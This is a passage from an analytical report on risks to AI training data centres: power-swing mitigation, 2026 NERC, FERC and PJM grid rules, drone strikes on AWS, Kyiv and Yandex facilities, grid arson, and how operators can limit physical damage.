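Operators can reduce the swings with software, chip settings or batteries, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* recommends combining the approaches.

The software remedy is to run meaningless calculations during pauses. Filling every dip completely on the 300 MW site would take an average of 50 MW, or 438,000 MWh a year, and cost about $26 million a year at $0.06 per kWh. This needs no new equipment, but nearly all the extra energy becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove. If the software crashes, the remedy may fail just as the load drops.

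Chip settings can reduce power swings closer to their source, by keeping power above a minimum and limiting how fast it changes. Raising the minimum from 200 to 270 MW would cut the swing from 100 to 30 MW and cost about $18 million a year. Limiting the rate of change removes the fast components of the swing. Spreading each 100 MW jump over four seconds would largely cancel its effect on a four-second oscillation, because the jump would push the oscillation equally in both directions. But the chips would then run below full power for the first seconds of each burst of computing, which slows training.

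A battery wastes little energy and does not slow the chips. Supplying 50 MW during each ten-second peak, it would deliver only 0.14 MWh at a time, but 4,320 peaks a day would add up to 600 MWh. That equals 24 full discharges a day of this site's five-minute UPS battery, which holds 25 MWh. A battery that lasts 5,000 full discharges would wear out in about seven months at that rate. Shallow discharges cause less wear than full ones, so it would last longer than this estimate, but the estimate makes the reports of batteries failing within months easier to believe. A larger battery spreads the wear, and capacitors tolerate frequent cycling better. Either way, an operator should be wary of relying on the same battery for daily smoothing and for emergencies.

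A fourth possibility is to stagger the work across a cluster. If two equal halves alternated exactly half a training step apart, their power swings would cancel each other. Ordinary synchronous training prevents this because the parts of the cluster wait for one another. Methods that remove this wait could allow it, but they would have to keep the halves from drifting back into sync.

### NERC's seven actions

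On 4 May 2026, NERC issued NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a Level 3 alert, after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. The alert has seven actions, all addressed to grid companies:

1. Planners specify the data they need to model each site, including UPS settings, protection, cooling load, on-site generation, how fast demand can change and what the chips are used for. Utilities put this list in their connection requirements.
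2. Planners study how much computing load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and which faults could make too much of it disappear.
3. Planners widen the list of changes that require a new study. It should include growth, new electrical settings and a switch to a very different use, such as turning a cryptocurrency mine into a training site.
4. Utilities test a site before it enters service, where possible at full load and at no load, and with the voltage 10% above and below normal, while the computing equipment is running.
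5. Planners and utilities correct problems on the grid side that would disconnect computing load after an ordinary fault. They also work with operators to extend ride-through as far as the equipment allows.
6. Utilities install recorders that capture how a site behaves during disturbances, or obtain access to the operator's own.
7. Grid operators set up direct communication with the sites and issue instructions to prevent emergencies.

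Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions in it. Although the data centre operator has no direct duty, a utility that follows the alert will ask for the site's settings and fault records and run tests there.

Good data can benefit the operator too. According to a 2025 ERCOT paper cited by Savalia, planners who doubt a site's settings should assume that it disconnects whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. The dips of 2024 would easily have met that condition. A site that can prove it performs better gets a more favourable model in its connection study.

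### From advice to binding standards

On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to keep to its own timetable for mandatory standards (docket RD26-7-000). FERC gave NERC until 31 December to file a first set of standards and said it expected the rules for registering data centres by the same date. It also required a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order came six days before the largest load loss in PJM's history.

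The proposed rules cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC's alert in May mentioned a draft threshold of 20 MW and 60 kV, so the final proposal covers fewer sites. It would cover the hypothetical 300 MW campus with its two 138 kV lines, even though that campus scores zero under CIP-014, but not a 60 MW site that draws all its power at 35 kV.

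Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, describes the three standards as they stood in August:

- CLO-001 covers connection studies and modelling. The site's owner cooperates with the studies, provides data on ride-through and recovery, and shows that its model matches the installed equipment. Updates are due at least every 13 months.
- CLO-002 covers daily operation. The site provides operating data, keeps a line of communication open and complies with the grid operator's instructions.
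- CLO-003 covers protection and records. The owner sets up a process for coordinating its protection settings, and whoever owns the main transformers records faults and disturbances there.

These standards would give utilities much of the information they lacked in Virginia, but they do not require sites to ride through grid disturbances. NERC left that requirement to a second set of standards, expected in 2027. NERC's working group has proposed basing a national voltage requirement on a modified version of the Texas rule.

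On 15 October, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the first set of standards was going to NERC's board. By 2 December, NERC and PJM had each submitted a proposal to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

### PJM's ride-through proposal

PJM acted before the national standard was in place. In June, FERC had criticised PJM because its tariff, the contract terms under which customers use its grid, had no ride-through or ramp-rate requirements for large loads. In September, after the July event, PJM (2026) proposed that large computing sites stay connected through any transmission fault that the grid's protection clears normally. It filed a version of the proposal with FERC on 16 November.

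The filing covers existing and future computing loads of 50 MW or more. A new site must demonstrate compliance before it can connect and operate. An existing site has one year from the rule's effective date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM has asked for an effective date of 16 January 2027, so existing sites would have until at least January 2028. PJM claims the requirements would have lessened the effects of the July event if they had been in force and data centres had followed them. That is plausible, since the fault cleared normally, but a similar event could happen before existing sites have to comply.

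| Rule | What it requires of the operator | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's Level 3 alert | Nothing directly; utilities may ask for data, tests and recorders | Issued on 4 May; not mandatory |
| FERC's order in RD26-7-000 | Nothing directly; it requires NERC to write standards | In force; further work plan due 1 March 2027 |
| NERC's CLO-001, 002 and 003 | Registration, data, communication, compliance with instructions, fault records | Filed with FERC in November; awaiting approval |
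| PJM's ride-through rule | Staying connected during specified voltage and frequency disturbances | Filed on 16 November; awaiting approval |
| Texas ride-through rule | Ride-through and a controlled return to normal demand | In effect since 1 August |
| National ride-through standard | Minimum performance during disturbances | In preparation; expected in 2027 |

The rules do less about swings in demand during normal operation. In its alert, NERC tells planners to collect data on how fast a site's demand can change, and PJM plans to develop ramp-rate requirements later. Until then, limits on swings depend largely on each utility's connection terms.

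### What ride-through means for a training site

These rules could change whether a UPS is worth buying. The grid loses a training site's entire load whether the site saves money by letting its chips shut down during a voltage dip or switches to batteries and does not switch back.

If ride-through becomes a condition of connecting, the site's operator must weigh the cost of complying against the cost of having no grid supply. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a month costs $146 million. Even a UPS as expensive as the $131 million set of diesel generators would cost less than one idle month.

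The equipment could be much smaller than a normal UPS, because the dips in Virginia each lasted less than a tenth of a second and a training site would not need minutes of stored energy to ride through them. Carrying the 131 MW facility for ten seconds takes about 0.36 MWh, a thirtieth of the energy in a five-minute battery. The equipment would still have to deliver the full 131 MW, recover quickly enough for several dips in a row and return the load to the grid smoothly.

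## What have physical attacks on data centres and power grids shown?

Batteries and ride-through settings don't help if an attack destroys a site's equipment. Evidence about such attacks was scarce until 2026, when strikes hit data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in Scientific American that Doug Madory, head of internet analysis at the security company Infoblox, expects 2026 to count as the first year in which drone strikes on data centres became common. None of the sites described here held a frontier training cluster, but two of the Russian ones housed supercomputers that train AI models.

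### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions, each with several availability zones at separate sites, so a customer that uses two zones can keep working if one fails. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and firefighting caused water damage at some sites.

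The drone strikes badly impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The ride-hailing app Careem, the delivery app Talabat and several financial services failed or slowed. In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline.

AWS customers could recover data they had stored elsewhere. The news publisher EnterpriseAM reports that Careem, Talabat and others were soon running again from AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM moved its own website too, and restored missing data by hand from its local computers.

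Recovery at the damaged sites has taken far longer. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Work on the other two UAE zones continued. AWS gave no completion date for either country and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

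According to AWS, the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the region's redundancy was designed to withstand. Zones work well against unrelated accidents. If each of three zones has a 1% chance per year of a disaster that disables it for months, and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing at least two zones in the same year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. That is once in roughly 3,400 years. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who targets two zones in the same week, because the losses are then no longer independent.

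The AWS statements quoted by Help Net Security and in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* do not specify how much data was lost or how many customers lost it. They also do not separate water damage from damage caused by fire and explosions. Tom's Hardware reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media claimed the missiles had destroyed it. AWS's wording is compatible with that claim but does not confirm it.

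### Hosting companies in Kyiv

On 23 September 2026, a Russian attack on Kyiv destroyed the data centre of MiroHost, a company that hosts websites and registers domain names. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. The same day's attacks cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around the city, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*.

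The loss of the building affected only about one in 20 MiroHost customers, because the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian equipment. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that this had roughly doubled the company's available capacity.

Outcomes elsewhere in the city depended heavily on similar preparations. Delo.ua's *Дата-центры "Яндекса" после атак* describes several cases. A strike on 25 September damaged a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which reported that it had lost no customer data and was running normally from reserve sites. The hosting company Cityhost lost some of its equipment and had to load backups onto servers abroad. Another operator, Omega Telecom, lost all the equipment at its main technical hub.

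MiroHost could not give even an approximate date for restoring its data centre building. Repairs in Kyiv were also risky because Russian forces attacked some sites more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026).

The full extent of the damage is uncertain. Antoniuk counts at least six damaged data centres, while Meduza cites a count of at least eight companies whose data centres the strikes had damaged or destroyed by 8 October. Meduza also reports, but does not confirm, the Russian Defence Ministry's claim that the sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. The accounts of services surviving the strikes come mostly from the companies, which have good reason to reassure their customers.

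### Three Yandex data centres

Two weeks later, drones hit three data centres of Yandex, the Russian company that runs the country's main search engine and a large cloud service. Some reports differ on the dates because the attacks took place overnight. UA.News' *Drones attacked Yandex's third data center in Russia* dates the third strike to the night of 10 October, and 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes* to the night of 11 October. Yandex announced the shutdown on Sunday the 11th, so the strike happened on the night of 10 to 11 October. The power figures below come from Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА*.

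| Site | Night of the attack | Approximate power | Immediate effect | AI supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, Ryazan region | 7–8 October | 12 MW | Complete shutdown | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga | 8–9 October | 63 MW | Several modules knocked out | None reported |
| Vladimir | 10–11 October | 40 MW | Complete shutdown | Galushkin |

The attacks interrupted email, payments, maps and many services that other companies ran on Yandex's cloud. A fire forced the Sasovo site to close. In Vladimir, UA.News reported that more than 80 cloud services stopped working, and the regional governor reported that two substations had shut down, leaving about 5,000 residents without electricity.

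Yandex restored its main services over three weeks. On 12 October its cloud was still in what the company called emergency mode, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026) reports that by 23 October engineers had restored access to 90.47% of cloud customers' data and opened a new site. By 29 October the key functions of all services were available again, the company said in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

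In November, Yandex put the final recovery rate for customer data at 97.16% and attributed the loss of the remaining 2.84% to critical equipment damage and a lack of backups on its platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, based on the cloud's reported size in 2025. Yandex claims that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

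The 2.84% probably understates how destructive the strikes were. If it is a share of all the data in Yandex's cloud, including data at sites the drones did not hit, the share lost at the damaged sites was higher. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* notes that the company has not disclosed how the losses were spread across its sites or how many customers they affected.

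The Sasovo data centre stood on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies defence companies, and Meduza considered it unclear which of the two the drones were meant to hit. The later strikes make the data centre a more plausible target. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) also reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described his country as responding "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

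### Did Yandex's supercomputers survive?

Yandex uses the three supercomputers to train language models, so their condition is the closest available evidence of how a strike affects training hardware. On 8 October the company could not yet confirm whether any equipment in Sasovo was repairable, the Cyprus Mail reported. In its first comment on the supercomputers, on 26 October, it announced that all three were unharmed and no longer at their old sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

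Outside specialists had expected much worse. The science publication T-invariant interviewed four of them for an article that Meduza (2026) republished on 15 October. They believed that smoke had probably done serious damage even where the flames had not reached the racks. Yandex cools much of its equipment by drawing in outside air, filtering it and blowing it past the servers. During a fire, that air can carry soot onto the circuit boards. Soot contains conductive carbon, so fine particles can short-circuit neighbouring contacts. Other combustion products corrode the metal. The specialists estimated that cleaning could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

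Yandex had access to the machines, and nothing in the article suggests that the specialists did. But the company had customers and investors to reassure, and no independent inspection has confirmed its statement. "Unharmed" could also describe a machine that only needed cleaning. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reports that the company gave no date for switching the computers back on. If they return to full performance within a few months, the worst predictions will have been wrong, at least for these machines.

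The estimates of replacement time are easier to reconcile. The Insider cites a source of the newspaper *Kommersant* who expected everything needed to replace the damaged infrastructure to arrive within six months. The estimate of years refers to Nvidia's AI chips, which Russia has had trouble obtaining since 2022. A company that can order these chips freely would probably wait less, though it would still have to queue for transformers.

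Even if the machines are intact, the attacks took them out of use. The machines from Sasovo were still off when Yandex announced the move, 18 days after they went down. At $2 per chip-hour, 18 idle days on a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost about $86 million. Search, maps and email came back sooner. An operator short of computing power has an obvious reason to serve its users before it resumes training.

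### Grid attacks in North Carolina and Berlin

The peacetime attacks on power grids caused much less lasting damage. On the evening of 3 December 2022, nearly ten years after the rifle attack at Metcalf, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers. The attack left generation and the wider transmission grid intact, and Duke Energy had restored power by 7 December. Two years later, the police had charged nobody and the motive was still unknown.

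The outage stayed local, so it was not the kind of loss the CIP-014 standard is meant to prevent. FERC ordered its review of the standard later the same month.

Berlin has had two large arson attacks on its grid. On 9 September 2025, a fire at two pylons in the south-east of the city damaged high-voltage cables and cut off about 50,000 customers. The last customers got power back after around 60 hours. An anonymous letter published online claimed responsibility and named companies in the nearby Adlershof technology park as the target.

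On 3 January 2026, another fire destroyed high-voltage cables in the south-west of the city, leaving about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses without power in freezing weather. The rest of the city kept its power. Supply was not fully restored until 7 January, a little over four days later. A letter in the name of the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a far-left militant group, claimed responsibility and presented the attack as a blow against the fossil-fuel industry. Anyone can post such a letter, so neither letter proves who was responsible.

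### Losing power and losing equipment

How long recovery takes depends mainly on what the attack destroys.

| Case | Main loss | When service returned | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the UAE | Buildings, power equipment and servers | Soon, for customers that could move | Data held only in one zone; no completion date after six months |
| AWS in Bahrain | The same, across several zones | Most customers moved elsewhere | The whole region and any data held only there |
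| MiroHost in Kyiv | The data centre | No interruption for about 19 customers in 20 | The building; no date given |
| Yandex | Infrastructure at three sites | About three weeks for key functions | 2.84% of cloud data; supercomputers not yet back on 26 October |
| Moore County | Two substations | About 4 days | Nothing for customers |
| Berlin, 2025 | High-voltage cables | About 2.5 days | Nothing for customers |
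| Berlin, 2026 | High-voltage cables | A little over 4 days | Nothing for customers |

The utilities restored service in two and a half to four days, while the data centre operators needed months or still cannot say how long they will need. One reason is that electricity is interchangeable, so a utility can supply customers through other lines or a temporary connection before it has replaced what burned. A cloud customer can switch to another company's servers, but only if its data still exists somewhere. The utilities also worked in peacetime, with roads open and suppliers available, so the type of equipment does not explain the whole gap.

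The financial losses differ just as much. Four days without power would cost about $19 million for a cluster of 100,000 chips, at $2 per chip-hour. If the chips survived but sat idle for six months without a usable building, the loss would be about $870 million. Destroying the chips and their site would cost $3.1 billion to $4.8 billion, based on the earlier estimates.

The best-supplied diesel generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site. That is about as long as the Moore County outage or the second Berlin one, so an operator that tried to train through either could have run out of fuel without a delivery. A large campus might also wait longer than a household for power to return. Utilities can often restore homes through small lines and mobile equipment, but a 300 MW load needs a high-voltage line and working transformers. If the attack destroys a transformer that has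 no spare, the operator's wait could be closer to that of AWS's customers than to that of Berlin's residents.

### Damage that nobody aimed at

Much of the harm in these cases happened away from the point of impact. A drone that landed near the AWS site in Bahrain damaged it. In the Gulf, water reached equipment that the explosions may have spared, and soot may have done the same in Russia. If the factory in Sasovo was the target, the data centre was affected only because it was nearby.

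An operator should also regard assets as exposed if collateral damage could reach them. Smoke can spread through every room that shares an air supply, and water runs down through the floors below a fire. One fire can therefore damage several assets at once, and an operator who ranks assets individually will overlook the combined loss.

Attacks can also cut power to places that were not the target. In Vladimir, thousands of residents lost power after the strike on the data centre. In Berlin, the attackers cut off tens of thousands of homes, though their target was a technology park if the first letter is genuine. A frontier site could likewise lose power because someone attacks another customer on the same lines, even if the attacker has no grievance against AI companies.

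Initial announcements seldom help establish what happened. AWS first described "objects" that had caused sparks and fire, and confirmed the drone strikes about a day later. Yandex told its cloud customers about a power outage in Sasovo without mentioning drones. A customer relying on either announcement might have waited for the power to return instead of moving its work immediately.

### What differs in wartime

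In peacetime, an outage usually ends once the damage is repaired, but the wartime operators had to allow for further strikes. Bahrain lost a second zone a month after the first strike, Russia attacked some of its Ukrainian targets again, and Yandex lost capacity at three sites in four days. A repaired building may therefore be hit again. Yandex moved its supercomputers away, and AWS helped customers relocate while it worked on the damaged sites.

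A reserve site in the same country protects against a fire at the first site, but in a war the enemy can reach both. MiroHost's reserve worked partly because it was abroad, in countries that Russia was not bombing. Russian companies have fewer such options because Russia's data-localisation rules restrict what they may store abroad, according to the newspaper Mint.

Customers may also receive no compensation for an outage. After the second strike, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that excludes liability for outages caused by drones, shelling or other military action, 1news.az reports. A company that rents its training cluster should check its contract for similar terms.

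### How far this applies to a frontier site far from a war

Most frontier training sites are in the United States, out of range of drone campaigns like those Yandex and AWS faced. Stokel-Walker cites Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who points out that large countries such as the United States and China have more room to build away from likely conflicts. The evidence on direct strikes is therefore the least applicable to those sites today.

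Attacks on data centres show that the risk at a chosen location can change quickly. This may matter over a site's lifetime, because a data centre takes years to build and cannot move. The strikes on Yandex began 15 days after the first large attack on Kyiv's data centres. The Gulf states had attracted large AI projects before the war. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, announced in May 2025, but had not signed a lease more than a year later. The strikes in the Gulf may not be the only reason for the delay.

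In peacetime, the grid attacks are the closer comparison. They happened in countries with reliable power and needed no army. The attackers had no known connection to the customers they cut off, and a data centre operator could not have protected the utility's equipment. There are also signs of hostility towards data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data centre, and that the FBI has increased its contacts with operators. It also cites a 2026 survey in which more than half of data centre professionals named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest risk to their infrastructure. However, the survey only measures concern, and the article describes no successful physical attack on a US data centre.

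Any fire in an electrical room can cause the same smoke and water damage, even without an attack. Frontier sites have one advantage over Yandex's, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts rely on liquid cooling and need less air. T-invariant's specialists thought that liquid-cooled parts would fare better in a fire. This is an informed opinion, not a measured result, and many liquid-cooled servers still contain some air-cooled parts.

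A frontier site is harder to replace than the Yandex data centres because it is much larger. The three Yandex data centres together were rated at about 115 MW, roughly a ninth of the computing capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site. Yandex says its largest supercomputer, Chervonenkis, has 199 servers. With eight GPUs in each, that makes about 1,600 chips. Yandex's three supercomputers work independently, so they can restart one at a time in different places. A synchronous run on 100,000 chips needs a single site, or a few closely connected ones, with enough power and cooling for all of them. Few such sites exist, and their owners keep them in use.

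MiroHost's solution of keeping a full reserve elsewhere would therefore mean buying a second cluster for billions of dollars. Protecting training progress is much cheaper than protecting the ability to resume training immediately. The checkpoint for Solar Open, the 102-billion-parameter model, took up about 1.3 terabytes. The data that Yandex could not restore was about 77,000 times as large. Even if a frontier model's checkpoint is 100 times larger than Solar Open's, storing a copy in another region costs almost nothing compared with a day of lost training. In both the Gulf and Russia, the customers who lost data permanently were those who had no copy outside the damaged equipment.

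The damage in these cases is probably worse than a typical attack would cause. A drone that misses, or a fire that goes out by itself, rarely makes the news, so the public record consists mostly of attacks that succeeded. The record also covers few sites, and nearly everything known about the equipment inside them comes from their owners. An operator can use this evidence to identify which kinds of loss last for months, but there is far too little of it to estimate the yearly chance that a frontier site will suffer one.

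## What can an operator do to limit physical damage to its compute?

Utilities repaired attacked grid equipment in days, while data centres that lost buildings and servers needed months. An operator therefore gains most by protecting chips, transformers and the buildings around them. It can use its own land and money to keep attackers away from this equipment, limit how much a single fire or blast destroys, and stock replacements. It can also keep part of its work at another site, which is the only measure that still helps if the whole site is lost.

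### Keeping intruders out

The choice of site comes first because the operator can't change it later. A neighbour that attracts attacks, like the defence supplier beside Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, puts the site at risk too. For projects abroad, *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises developers to weigh regional stability and the host country's laws. Remote land is cheaper and leaves room for a wide perimeter, but the police may take longer to arrive.

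The farther equipment is from the fence, the harder it is to see and to damage from outside. Moving the fence out by 100 metres on every side of a campus one kilometre square takes another 44 hectares of land, but delays a running intruder by less than half a minute. The alarm therefore has to go off when an intruder reaches the fence, and the walls and locked doors around the equipment have to hold for longer than the guards need to get there.

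Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. At an assumed $50 an hour, ten posts cost $4.4 million a year, slightly less than an operator loses when a cluster of 100,000 chips sits idle for one day.

Because fences don't stop people who work at the site, an operator can check the backgrounds of staff and contractors, limit each person to the rooms their job requires, and have two people present for work on equipment that has no substitute. WilmerHale also recommends finding out which companies service power and cooling equipment and who ultimately controls those companies.

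These measures mainly reduce the risk of theft, vandalism, arson and sabotage by insiders. They don't protect the utility's lines outside the fence, and they offer little protection against attacks from the air. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most security standards for data centres focus on restricting physical access.

### Drones: what a US company may do

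Few drone incidents at data centres have become public, according to Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026). But US police have uncovered attempts to use drones to damage power stations in Pennsylvania and Tennessee, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*.

A US company may watch for drones. Radars and passive radio sensors, which listen without transmitting, can get approval under existing rules, according to the Federal Communications Commission's order *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026). The legal risk begins when a sensor reads the signals between a drone and its pilot, because federal surveillance laws may then apply. The Pentagon holds that its systems respect privacy if they analyse only a signal's physical properties and not its content,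 according to WaterISAC's *U.S. Department of War Publishes New Guidance on Counter-Drone Technology*, but a private company can't assume that this reasoning covers its own sensors. CISA urges owners to consult a lawyer before buying detection equipment, according to HSToday's *CISA Releases UAS Drone Detection Technology Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*.

Some newer drones transmit no control signals, so passive radio sensors alone can miss them. Suppliers quote from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions for counter-drone systems. Guards also need to know which flights are normal. CISA's *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance* (2025) suggests mapping routine activity, such as delivery routes and areas where hobbyists fly.

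Detection can reduce damage even if nobody stops the drone. If radar detects a drone 5 kilometres away, flying towards the site at 100 kilometres an hour, staff have three minutes before it arrives. That could be enough to move away from exposed equipment, close the air intakes and save a checkpoint.

A company generally cannot legally stop a drone. Section 333 of the Communications Act prohibits deliberately interfering with authorised radio communications, which rules out jamming. Taking control of a drone may break computer-crime law, and shooting it down may break federal laws against destroying aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

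In 2020 only four federal departments (Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security) had authority to act against drones, according to Security Today's *Interagency Issues Advisory on Use of Technology* (2020). The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, extended this authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and correctional agencies, but not to infrastructure owners. Federal agencies must tell Congress whether local forces can protect critical infrastructure and, if not, how the authority might be extended to owners, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*.

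An operator can't get around this by hiring guards to work for the police, because the rules let agencies certify their own officers and employees but not contractors. European officials are considering going further by giving utilities and infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

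### What local police can do

The new powers help a data centre only if its local police have qualified to use them. Officers can get certified online to detect drones, but to disable them they must take a two-week course at an FBI training centre in Alabama. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, the Congressional Research Service reports. The US Chamber of Commerce calls the single location an unnecessary bottleneck (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*). In November the FBI still could not keep up with demand, according to FedScoop's *Midterm results won’t impact counter-drone efforts, DHS secretary predicts*.

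Qualified police must also give notice at least 30 days before a counter-drone operation and submit a signed plan at least 7 days before, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). An officer certified only for detection may not disable a drone even in an emergency. Critical infrastructure sites can have a standing plan, valid for up to 365 days, so an operator that wants this protection should ask for one before there is a threat.

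The legal basis for police jamming is also in dispute. An FCC bureau ruled in July that police acting under the new rules can share the federal government's immunity from Section 333. CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that Congress chose not to exempt local agencies and that jamming could disrupt lawful communications. The FCC's temporary permission to use the radio spectrum lasts 180 days from 2 July, so it expires at the end of December unless the FCC renews it.

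A police force near a large campus may have only a handful of officers on duty. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that operators should involve the local force before construction. The operator could pay for joint training or special equipment. Mike Chapman, sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres, wants operators and emergency services to rehearse their plans and test whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m.

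An operator would benefit from agreeing with police in advance on when it may restart and how investigators could release undamaged areas first. Police may want to preserve evidence in a damaged building, but keeping a whole cluster of 100,000 chips off would cost the company $200,000 an hour, or $2.4 million over 12 hours.

Police and operators also need to distinguish threats from lawful opposition. Many residents object to data centres over their use of power, water and land, and Police1 warns against treating their protests as a security threat.

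### Limiting what a single event destroys

A January 2026 Pentagon guide describes ways to defend against drones without attacking them. SlashGear's *Camo, Nets & More* reports that it recommends hardening sites with walls, reinforced roofs and overhead nets, obscuring the drone operator's view, and extending the guarded area beyond the fence. The guide was written for military commanders and police, but WaterISAC considers it suitable for infrastructure owners too (*U.S. Department of War Publishes New Guidance for Physical Protection*, 2026).

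Operators can hide where critical equipment stands on a gigawatt campus, though they can't hide the campus itself. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators put protective screens around generators and ventilation units. The screens must leave room for enough airflow to keep generators and transformers from overheating.

Separating critical equipment matters as much as strengthening it. Large transformers usually contain flammable oil, so a fire in one can spread to the next unless a wall or a wide gap separates them. The same principle applies to the two incoming power lines, duplicate UPS rooms, and checkpoint storage.

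Dividing a site into fire compartments limits how many chips one fire can destroy. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips, worth $3.1 billion to $4.8 billion, has a 1% chance of a serious fire over its life, and that the fire would destroy every chip if there were no internal barriers. Ten equal compartments would limit the loss to a tenth of the chips, reducing the expected loss by $28 million to $43 million. Each compartment needs its own drains and air supply to contain water and smoke.

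Smoke is a particular problem for halls cooled with outside air. An operator can fit dampers that close the intakes when sensors detect smoke, or use a closed system that recirculates air through a cooler. Filters catch some soot, but finer filters need more fan power. Liquid-cooled halls need less of this protection.

The Russian government recommends that new data centres protect server halls, cooling and power supplies from shockwaves and shrapnel, according to Cybernews' *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers*. The best published cost figures also come from Russia. Roman Chustuzian of the investment firm KAMA FLOW estimates that barriers, nets, sensors and redundant connections account for 5% to 10% of a site's cost, which he considers clearly better than losing 87% of its value, TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* reports.

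His comparison leaves out the probability of an attack. Even if the protection worked perfectly, spending 5% to 10% to avoid an 87% loss would be justified only if the chance of that loss over the site's life were at least about 6% to 11%. Counting the months of downtime as part of the loss would lower these thresholds. The chance may well be that high for a prominent data centre in Russia today, but it is very unlikely to be that high for one in Ohio.

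Protecting only the building costs less, because most of a frontier site's value is in its chips. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average US building cost of $11.7 million per megawatt of computing load. The 131 MW facility for 100,000 chips has about 109 MW of computing load, so spending 5% to 10% of its building cost on protection would come to $64 million to $128 million. That spending would break even if it lowered the chance of losing the site by roughly 1.3 to 4 percentage points. Cheaper measures, such as walls between transformers and dampers on air intakes, are easier to justify because they also limit damage from ordinary fires.

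### Spares and delivery times

Electrical equipment now takes so long to replace that keeping spares can matter more than building physical barriers. Power Magazine, citing a second-quarter 2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, gives average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect a power plant to high-voltage lines. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives an average of 44 weeks for switchgear. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity transformers could reach four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026).

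These figures change the ranking for the hypothetical 300 MW campus. That ranking was based on assumed times of 500 days to replace a transformer and 30 days to restore the switchgear.

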